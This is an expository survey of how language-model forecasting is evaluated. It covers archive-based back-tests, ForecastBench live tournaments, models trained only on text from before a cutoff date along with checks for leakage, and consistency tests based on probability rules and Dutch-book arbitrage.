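Researchers can more securely stop a model from finding outcomes through search by replacing the live web with a fixed archive. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *HINDCAST*, built one from 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments written between January 2024 and January 2026. Searches of the archive return only posts created before the forecast date. The researchers tested nine open models, all older than the events in the test, on 216 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events.

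Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models. The best result was Qwen3-32B's improvement from 0.234 to 0.179. Search therefore seems to help forecasters even when it cannot reveal the answer, but the benefit depended heavily on the subject and was greatest for sports and awards. On entertainment questions, the archive made the models' forecasts worse. Most of these questions were about whether a certain song would top the American chart, and the answer was nearly always "no". The models found excited posts from fans and took them as evidence for "yes".

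The average benefit is probably overstated, because Ye and colleagues used the known outcomes to choose the questions. They kept only questions for which an automated search of earlier posts had found strong support for the outcome that occurred. They did this to make sure the archive was relevant, but someone forecasting a real future event cannot know whether the available evidence supports the outcome that will occur.

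A larger archive test came out in September 2026. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, combine 18.8 million dated news articles with 1,568 Polymarket events, and have models forecast each event on several successive dates. They tested 12 models on 230 of the events. Research tools improved the scores of all 12, but none did as well as the market's own prices on the same dates. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498. (Most events had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores are not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.)

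An archive controls what a model can look up but not what it learned in training. Researchers therefore need to test each new model on questions from after its training cutoff, unless they use models trained only on text from before the forecast date.

### Waiting for the outcome

A live test avoids leakage by asking about events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, regularly issues new sets of 500 questions and scores the answers as events unfold. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and half from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. Epoch AI notes that the outcomes cannot be in the training data because nobody knows them when the models answer.

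The human standard on ForecastBench is a group of *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported that they still outperformed every model, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081. In the institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters' lead was 0.017 points, and the institute extrapolated that models would match them in November 2026. That lead is well below the smallest leakage that Zhang and Stadie could detect, so a back-test could not have measured it reliably.

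The models probably caught up with superforecasters a few months early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above them on market questions. The institute says the results are more consistent with equal accuracy than with an AI lead.

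The comparison between models and humans is less reliable than the comparison between models. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute must estimate how they would do on today's. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that developers now know what kinds of database questions to expect, an advantage the superforecasters lacked. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the point is sound. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

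Scores on the market questions also depend on other people's forecasts. Entrants in the main tournament can see each question's market price from ten days before the forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the public data up to August, calculates what an entrant would score by submitting that price unchanged. The score is (1 − √*b*) × 100, where *b* is the adjusted Brier score, so a guess of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

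| Entrant | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecast that the price would stay the same. Dominus also tested 527 entries against the newer price from the day forecasts were due, which no entrant had been shown. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than that price and none did significantly better.

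A high score on these questions is therefore mainly evidence that a system can use a market price well and occasionally improve on it. Few markets exist for events decades away or for the effects of policies nobody has adopted, and the ForecastBench models did little better than guessing when they had no price. Those were simple test models. A system such as Cassi's might do much better without a price, but its score on market questions isn't evidence that it would.

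### From weeks to decades

All these tests cover short periods. In the Hindcast test, half the forecasts were for questions that closed within about 23 days. Every event in Forecast-Dojo began and ended within a year, and ForecastBench has existed only since 2024. A developer who wants to forecast 2040 has to extrapolate from weeks or months to more than a decade.

Long-range questions that people have already asked cannot fill the gap. One question in the sets that Paleka and colleagues examined was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Such a question can resolve before its deadline only if the event happens, so nearly all long-range questions that have already resolved will have the answer "yes". A fair test of 14-year forecasts needs questions from at least 14 years ago and a model with no knowledge of the years since.

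Even with such a model, history would supply few independent tests. Political questions about 2025 depend heavily on who won the American presidential election in 2024, so a model forecasting from 2023 could assume one winner throughout. As Paleka and colleagues point out, it would look excellent about half the time and terrible otherwise. If the errors on any two of *n* questions have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as informative as

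*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With 1,000 questions and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. Long-range questions about the same period are likely to share more than that, since one war or financial crisis can affect most of them.

A developer could instead measure how accuracy declines over short periods and extend the trend. In Forecast-Dojo, models with research tools had an average Brier score of 0.670 in the first third of an event's life and 0.606 in the last third, so forecasts made further ahead were somewhat worse. But very different trends can fit the same short record. In an invented example, a model's advantage over stating how often such events usually happen is 0.08 Brier points one month ahead and 0.04 a year ahead. If the advantage halves each time the forecast looks 12 times as far ahead, it will still be 0.02 at 12 years. If it halves every 11 months,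 it will be about 0.00001 by then.

A longer record would help distinguish these trends, but only for the kinds of events it contains. Several past pandemics have killed more than a million people, so a researcher could compare forecasts of pandemics with what happened. For an event with no precedent, such as the first use of a new kind of weapon, a researcher can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, but no back-test can show whether they are accurate.

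## Models trained only on text from before a given date

The direct way to prevent leakage is to forecast with a model trained only on text written before the events in question. A model trained only on text from before 1931 cannot have memorized what happened in 1936, so a correct forecast has to come from what people had written by the end of 1930. Developers cannot reliably delete later knowledge from a finished model, so they train a new one for each cutoff date.

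### Two families of models

Economists built one family of these models to test trading strategies on past prices. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes two models for each year from 1999 to 2024: ChronoBERT, which fills in missing words, and ChronoGPT, which continues a text. Each year's version is the previous year's model trained further on the new year's text. A companion paper, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), adds versions that follow instructions.

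In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models separately, using about 2,000 processor-hours for each. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, so the training data includes no page collected after the cutoff, though a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s.

The other family is historical models, which their developers intend mainly for research on the past and on how language models generalise. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) chose a cutoff of the end of 1930 because American copyright had expired on works up to that date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) stopped at the last year before the First World War. They also describe Ranke-4B, a set of models by a team of economic historians, but did not test it.

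| Model | Parameters | Training text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT | 149 million and 124 million | 7 billion up to 1999, then 65 billion more by 2024 | Every year, 1999–2024 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | About 1.5 billion | About 70 billion | Every year, 1999–2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion for each model | Every year, 2013–2024 |
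| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | Several, 1913–1946 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |

Modern knowledge can also enter a model when developers teach it to answer questions, because the example conversations usually come from modern people or AI models. For DatedGPT, a modern model turned each year's documents into questions and answers, and a program rejected any pair containing a word that was neither in the source document nor on a short list of words like "the" and "because". Luo and colleagues applied a similar rule to TypewriterLM's answers. Levine and colleagues instead used Claude models to grade talkie's replies and to chat with it, and they concede that this shaped its behaviour. An earlier version answered in bulleted lists after this process.

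### Checking that the cutoff holds

The simplest check for leakage is to ask a model about events after its cutoff. In a test by He and colleagues, each ChronoBERT model filled in the name of the president who took office after a given election. No model named a president who first won after its cutoff. The one correct answer about a later election came from the 2020 model, which gave Donald Trump for 2024. The researchers did not count this as leakage, because the models tended to name a recent or famous president when they lacked the answer. In their similar tests of ChronoGPT-Instruct, it gave 76 correct answers out of 80 about major events before the cutoff and none out of 76 about later ones.

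One check for contamination treats a model's correct forecast of an event after the cutoff date, such as an election, as a sign that its training data included later text. This is reasonable for models too weak to forecast elections, but an uncontaminated model that could forecast them would fail the check. Knowledge of later details that nobody could have foreseen is better evidence of contamination.

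In an example that Levine and colleagues published, talkie, the 1930 model, named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed several New Deal laws. (They attribute the answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in their caption, but in their text they attribute this information to an earlier 7-billion version.) A well-informed person in 1930 might have guessed Roosevelt, who was then governor of New York, but not the National Recovery Act. The larger model also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had trained a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but it missed some. Later text can enter through a wrong date in a catalogue or a modern introduction to an old book.

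Another check measures how much a text surprises the model. If the model gives a text of *n* bytes the probability *P*, its surprise is

−log₂(*P*)/*n* bits per byte.

Luo and colleagues computed models' surprise at 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia timelines. Average surprise rose from 1.24 for events before the training cutoff to 1.60 for later ones in TypewriterLM, and from 1.14 to 1.61 in talkie. A modern Llama model showed no such rise over the same centuries. Yan and colleagues ran a similar test on company news headlines and found that each DatedGPT model's surprise began to rise around its cutoff.

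A few leaked documents would barely affect an average, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. To meet the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a true detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail.

| Instruction-trained model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
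|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low figures for later events are weaker evidence against leakage than they look, because the models also failed to recall most events from before their cutoffs. If TypewriterLM would recall a leaked event as often as an earlier one, then about 3% of later events had leaked, based on its recall rates under the relaxed standard (0.6/20.3). If leaked events appear in fewer documents than earlier events do, the model would recall them less often, and the true share would be higher.

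Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of post-1913 information to their probable sources. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that began in 1789. The library's date field can list a later volume under the year its series began, so volumes published long after 1913 passed the filter.

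### How much predictive power came from leakage

A series of yearly models lets researchers compare the same design with and without knowledge of the future. Yan and colleagues had DatedGPT models label 61,290 sets of company headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price, then compared the labels with the next day's returns. To exclude knowledge of the future, they had the previous year's model label each year's headlines. For comparison, they had the 2024 model label all of them.

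| | Clean models | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return for a label one standard deviation higher | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points |
| Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) | 3.20 | 3.65 |

The models trained only on text from before the cutoff date reproduced about 86% of the apparent effect on returns, so leakage of later text accounts for at most about 14% of it, if the 2024 model had no other advantage or disadvantage.

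Yan and colleagues emphasise a different figure, a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points. They predicted returns from the clean label and the difference between the 2024 model's label and the clean one. The premium is the extra return for each standard deviation of that difference. It measures how informative the 2024 model's disagreements with the clean label were, so it does not mean that nearly all of the 33.0 points came from leakage.

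Some of this premium could arise without any leakage. If two clean models read the same headline and make independent errors, their combined readings predict returns better than either reading alone, so the second model's disagreements with the first would still help. If the true content of the headlines has variance 1 and each model's errors have variance *v*, the difference between their readings gets a weight of 1/(2 + *v*), or one third when *v* = 1. A perfect reading used alone would get a weight of 1. Running the same calculation on two clean models, such as the 2014 and 2015 models on headlines from 2016, would show how much of the premium to subtract.

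Songrun He and colleagues had found little leakage in a similar task. Portfolios based on ChronoBERT had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80, compared with 4.90 for Llama 3.1, a model more than 50 times as large whose training text covered the whole test period. But they used the language models only to turn headlines into numbers. A separate regression learned from earlier months how those numbers related to returns, and it could partly make up for a weaker language model.

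When He and colleagues asked the models directly for a verdict, the clean model's Sharpe ratio was 0.95, while two larger modern models scored 1.53 and 1.76. They concluded that at least 54% to 62% of the larger models' apparent success would survive without leakage. They call this a conservative lower bound because the clean model was also smaller and was trained on much less text. A third modern model, smaller than the clean one, scored only 0.38 although its training text covered the whole period, so ability evidently mattered at least as much as leakage in this task.

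### Whether clean models anticipate later events

The stock tests score predictions of later events, but only a day ahead, and the models receive the relevant news before predicting. None of the papers on historical models discussed here reports a scored test of long-range forecasts, or of whether a model can make a discovery that people first made after its cutoff.

Levine and colleagues come closest to measuring foresight. They measured talkie's surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They call this an early attempt to measure anticipation, but the descriptions cover only events that happened, and surprise may also rise because later descriptions contain unfamiliar names and words. To measure foresight, a researcher could write questions from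 documents of 1930, including questions about things that never happened, and calculate a Brier score for the model's probabilities.

Levine and colleagues propose asking whether a model could arrive at inventions made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter patented in 1935. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They do not report attempting either test.

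One test measured whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. A model passed a problem if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The historical models did far worse than models trained on the web, though larger ones did slightly better. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. In one, the model replaced a plus sign with a minus to turn a program that encoded a message into one that decoded it. This shows some ability to apply old knowledge to a new task, but the model could already see from the examples what programs look like.

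### Whether models represent the past faithfully

A historical model might still be a good guide to what people thought at the time. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Most of the reference answers come from the texts themselves. One question asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. The correct answer is the one that the nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have given in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One wrong answer comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credited Macaulay.

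Many such questions have several good answers. When a model writes freely, Underwood and colleagues score 346 of the questions as follows:

1. An AI judge compares every pair of reference answers, which include at least one genuine answer and several wrong ones, and picks the better of each pair.
2. A *Bradley–Terry model*, which resembles a chess rating system, turns these choices into strengths. An answer of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability e^*a*/(e^*a* + e^*b*).
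3. The judge compares the model's answer with the reference answers, which gives it a strength on the same scale.
4. A formula converts that strength into a score. To set the formula, the team took questions with several genuine answers, held one out and scored it as if a model had written it. The average held-out answer gets 0.90.

A model can score well with an answer that differs from the recorded one if the judge finds it about as good as another genuine answer. For the other 520 questions, which mostly have clearer answers, the model passes if the judge finds its answer at least as good as the genuine one.

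The team also scored open models by the probability each assigned to the genuine answers and to the wrong ones, without having the models generate text.

| Method and model | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood: talkie, before instruction training | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Likelihood: the same design trained on the web | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
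| Free writing: talkie, after instruction training | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Free writing: GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Free writing: GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie also had the best overall Brier score, 0.157, when answers were scored by likelihood. Style explains much of its lead, because the probability of a long answer depends heavily on its wording. A model trained on modern text may therefore assign a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern prose than to a genuine one from 1880. When Underwood and colleagues trained a small Qwen model further on period text, its gap-filling score rose from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's.

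Free writing also requires a model to follow complicated instructions, and talkie often could not manage even the gap-filling questions. A modern reasoning model can draft an answer, notice its faults and revise it. When Underwood and colleagues showed such models their own poor answers beside genuine ones, the models picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. In free writing, a model also needs to produce only one suitable answer, whereas likelihood scoring tests whether its probabilities fit the period.

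GPT-6 Astra's success is therefore evidence that it can imitate a writer of 1922, not that it could have forecast 1936 from what that writer knew. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate period manners in such imitations, with too many thees and thous and overly pious women.

### From a small clean model to a large one

Developers cannot test how well a leading model forecasts by training a version of it only on text from before 1930, because too little of that text survives. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Machine transcriptions of old books are also poor training data. With the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human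 ones. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

Levine and colleagues measured how much the date limit reduces overall performance by comparing talkie with a model trained on modern text. The two models have the same architecture and were trained with the same amount of computing, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*. The modern model did better on standard tests, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halved the gap in knowledge. The two models did similarly well on language understanding and arithmetic.

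If a small model trained only on text up to 1930 forecast the next 14 years well, a much larger model with better data would probably be at least as good at similar questions, but if the small model failed, the larger one might still succeed. Even a good record for the small model would be only weak evidence that the larger model's probabilities were accurate, since the larger model might be more confident and make different mistakes.

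Training clean models of several sizes would make the comparison more useful. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with model size and worsens further into the future. They could use the smaller models to predict the largest one's score before testing it. A correct prediction would support extrapolating to somewhat larger models, although a leading model also differs in its training methods and in the century its text comes from.

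## Testing whether predictions are consistent with one another

Unlike a back-test, a consistency test does not require known outcomes, so researchers can use it on questions whose outcomes nobody will ever know. They ask a model several logically related questions, each in a separate session so that the model has no access to its other answers, and look for contradictions.

Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that an ethics committee would eventually ban all experiments on animals, and a 20% chance that it would eventually ban experiments on apes. A ban on all animal experiments includes a ban on ape experiments, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. At least one of them must be wrong, even though nobody knows what the committee would decide. A consistency test therefore examines a model's predictions about the unobserved case itself, whereas back-tests and held-out regimes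 examine its predictions about other cases.

### Rules that probabilities must obey

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules, and the table lists the main ones. P(A) is the probability the model gives for A, and the last column shows invented answers that break each rule.

| Rule | Requirement | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
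| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.6 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B), if A and B mean the same | 0.4 and 0.7 |
| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B | 0.3 and 0.2 |
| Conjunction | max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)) | 0.7 and 0.8, with 0.4 for both |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.4 and 0.5, with 0.3 for both |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.2 given B, 0.6 given not B, 0.5 for B, but 0.7 for A |

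The limits on a conjunction are the Fréchet bounds from the drug trial, applied to any two events.

A model's predicted probabilities can be consistent in every pair and still be inconsistent as a set. Suppose three candidates are competing for one post and a model gives each a 0.4 chance of winning. Any two of these probabilities add up to 0.8, so any pair could be right. But all three add up to 1.2, and the total can't exceed 1 because only one candidate can win.

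### De Finetti's theorem and arbitrage profit

A theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 covers all such cases at once. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using it to evaluate language models. If a model had to trade bets at the probabilities it states, and it gave an event a probability of 0.4, anyone could buy a ticket from it for 0.40 that pays 1 if the event happens, or sell it the same ticket at that price. A *Dutch book* is a combination of such bets that earns the model's trading partner a profit whatever happens. According to the theorem, a finite set of stated probabilities allows no Dutch book if and only if a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

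The "if" half holds because, when all the probabilities come from one distribution, every ticket costs exactly its expected value under that distribution. Any combination of tickets then has an expected profit of zero, so it cannot make a profit in every outcome. The "only if" half means that whenever the probabilities don't come from one distribution, some combination of tickets makes a profit in every outcome. A researcher who can search all the combinations can therefore detect any inconsistency without a list of rules.

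The *arbitrage profit* is the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, define it as

max over *b* of [min over *j* of Σ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)], with Σ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here *p*ᵢ is the stated probability of event *i*, and *b*ᵢ is the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise. The inner minimum finds the worst outcome for the bettor, and the outer maximum finds the stakes that make this worst outcome as good as possible. Linear programming, a standard method, solves the problem exactly.

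In one example, a model assigned probabilities to ranges of a share's next-day return, measured in standard deviations.

| Range | Stated probability | Bet |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| 0 to 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a ticket |
| −1 to 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a ticket |

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor pays 0.7833/3 = 0.2611 for the first two bets and receives 0.8167/3 = 0.2722 for the third. If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 1/3 on one of the narrow ranges and pays out 1/3 on the wide one. Otherwise, no bet pays out. Either way, the bettor keeps the initial difference of about 0.011.

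Andrews and Sarkar show that a set of answers can be made consistent by changing each one by no more than the arbitrage profit, and that no smaller limit would work. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 would make them consistent. Whatever the right probabilities are, at least one of the three answers is therefore wrong by at least 1.1 percentage points.

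### Chess positions, bail decisions and early forecasts

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for mistakes in models whose answers nobody is skilled enough to mark. They began with Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. On 200,000 random positions of this kind, the program's evaluation, which runs from −1 to 1, usually changed little, but it changed by more than 0.5 in about 0.09% of them. In those cases, an amateur can see that at least one of the two evaluations is badly wrong, without knowing which.

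Fluri and colleagues also tested judgments about bail. If a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can observe whether the suspect would have committed a crime on release, so they altered suspects' criminal records and asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail on each version. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

The forecasting test used questions about events up to 2050 and scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1. A score above 0.2 counted as a strong violation. For negation, this meant that the probabilities given to an event happening and not happening added up to more than 1.2 or less than 0.8.

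| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Steady change over time (for example, the number of people who have climbed Everest cannot fall) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule: P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent on the simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. Random variation between answers explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose to 17.3%. So a model that has learned to pass one check may not have become more consistent in general.

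### Whether consistent models are more accurate

A consistency test would be more useful if its result also indicated how accurate a model is. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tested whether it does, with forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the outcomes became known after the models' training cutoffs. The team generated sets of related questions from questions like these for each of the ten rules.

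Their version of arbitrage profit uses a market whose prices move as the bettor trades. If a model gives probability *a* to a statement and *b* to its negation, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)].

This is zero when *a* + *b* = 1. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, the value the team chose as the threshold for failing a check. For answers of 0.89 and 0.01 it is about 0.057, although both pairs have sums that differ from 1 by 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs. The moving-price version gives more weight to errors near 0 or 1, since the difference between 1% and 11% matters more to most decisions than the difference between 50% and 60%.

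The table shows how strongly forecasters' average violation of each rule correlated with their Brier scores. Higher values are worse on both measures, so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
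| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional-probability check was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions. The negation check was unreliable, and on the news questions the forecasters that violated it more were somewhat more accurate. The checks may differ because a forecaster can pass some of them without knowing anything. A forecaster who always says 50% satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and total probability, but fails the conditional rule, which requires the probability that both events happen to be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

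Paleka and colleagues caution that part of the correlation exists because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that has nothing to do with forecasting, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. The combined consistency score correlated only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional-probability check correlated much better, but it was the best of ten rules on one of the question sets, and eight models are a small sample for choosing the best rule. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how far the answers depart from what random sampling would produce, correlated better with accuracy overall, at 0.85 and 0.66.

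### Three thousand checks on questions about 2028

Paleka and colleagues also published a test whose answers nobody yet knew. They had a language model write 900 questions, dated 1 October 2024, about events up to 2028, such as whether Switzerland would hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 1 January 2028. From these they made 3,000 sets of related questions to check, 300 for each of the ten rules.

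A baseline forecaster based on GPT-4o failed 66% of the benchmark's conditional-probability checks, 49% of its negation checks and 7% of its implication checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) later used the benchmark to compare a small model, Qwen3-8B, before and after reinforcement learning. It reports that violations fell by 15% overall on the arbitrage measure and by 75% for conjunctions, but became worse for negation. According to Andrews, the training rewarded the model for forecasting outcomes and did not target consistency.

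When the questions resolve, researchers can calculate Brier scores for forecasts made years in advance and compare them with the consistency scores. The 2024 correlations came from questions that resolved within a few months. If the conditional-probability check still identifies the better forecasters over three years, researchers will have more reason to use it for questions about 2040. If the correlation disappears, they will know that it does not hold for even three years.

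The comparison needs forecasts from many models, all made without knowledge of the outcomes. After the events, researchers cannot collect such forecasts from a forecaster that uses live web search or that its developer has withdrawn. They could still question an open model such as Llama 3.1 in 2028, because its training data ended before the events. Some forecasts will also be impossible to score. If a question asks what will happen given a Swiss referendum and Switzerland holds none, there is no outcome to compare with the forecast, so the rule that looked most informative in 2024 will also have the most unscored forecasts.

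Anyone can train a model on the published questions. Paleka and colleagues point out that accidental training on them does less damage than it would with an ordinary test, because the dataset contains no answers. They still suggest keeping part of a future version secret, so that developers cannot train a model specifically to pass.

### Fifteen models and tomorrow's share prices

Newer forecasters still make inconsistent predictions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found that a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search broke the negation and implication rules and gave sets of mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that did not add up to 1. They then trained a second model to reconcile its answers. Andrews and Sarkar (September 2026) measured how much models differ in consistency.

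Researchers gave 15 models a share's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next trading day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Each model answered a separate query about each event, for 100 pairs of a share and a date. Because the researchers knew how all 14 events were related, they could calculate the full arbitrage profit instead of checking selected rules.

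The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. For a typical share, changing each of GPT-OSS-120B's answers by at most about 0.2 percentage points would make them consistent, but at least one of Mistral's would have to change by about 20 points. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

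Consistency also distinguished the models more clearly than accuracy did. Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in arbitrage profit but only 32 in Brier score. Daily returns are mostly luck, so 100 share-dates contain little information about which model forecasts better, whereas a contradiction between forecasts is visible immediately. When outcomes are scarce, a developer could use consistency to choose between models, provided that the consistency and accuracy rankings also agree on the questions that matter to the developer.

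This may not always hold. The study covers one narrow subject, and a general difference in ability could again explain the correlation. Some of the models also had training cutoffs later than the returns they were predicting, which could have improved their Brier scores.

The same model's consistency depended heavily on how the researchers questioned it. Most of their experiments on this used GPT-OSS-120B, which they chose partly because it seemed particularly consistent.

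| Change to the query | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Ask about all 14 events in one query | Fell almost to zero |
| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Fell |
| Average five answers to each question | Fell slightly |
| Add joint questions about two shares | Rose by 0.0024 |
| Name the company, or add a news headline | Rose |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Rose in most cases, by up to about ten times |

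The irrelevant remarks came from an imaginary person requesting the forecast, who mentioned, for instance, having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The remarks with the largest effects were that the person felt optimistic, and that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%. Suppose a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1. If the gut-feeling remark moves both of them the same fraction of the way towards 70%, they will add up to more than 1.

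Averaging helped little because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. The contradictions were therefore mostly stable features of how the model answers each question. The model could produce consistent probabilities when a single query presented all the events together. But a company whose customers each ask one question would get the less consistent answers, so a developer should test the model in the way people will use it.

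Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years later. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, three to four times the next-day figure. Researchers could calculate these figures immediately, although nobody will know the ten-year outcomes until 2035. Forecasts usually become less accurate for more distant dates, but the figures hardly change between two years and ten, which suggests that they should not be treated as a measure of accuracy.

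### Averaging over something hidden

Many predictions depend on a fact that the predictor has to infer. For example, a prediction about whether a factory will close may depend on whether the newspaper that reported the closure is careful. A model can estimate the chance of closure directly, or it can estimate the chance that the newspaper is careful, predict the chance of closure in each case, and take the weighted average. Both methods should give the same answer, by the law of total probability.

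*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether predictions are consistent with one another in seven recent models in October 2026. The motivation was Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero for a system that predicts without pursuing goals and can average over possible explanations. If the two routes give different predictions, the one a user gets depends on how someone breaks down the question.

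In one of Potash's items, three sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probabilities follow from the figures in the prompt. One newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if it is careful and 0.374 if it is not, so the chance of closure is

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 ≈ 0.307.

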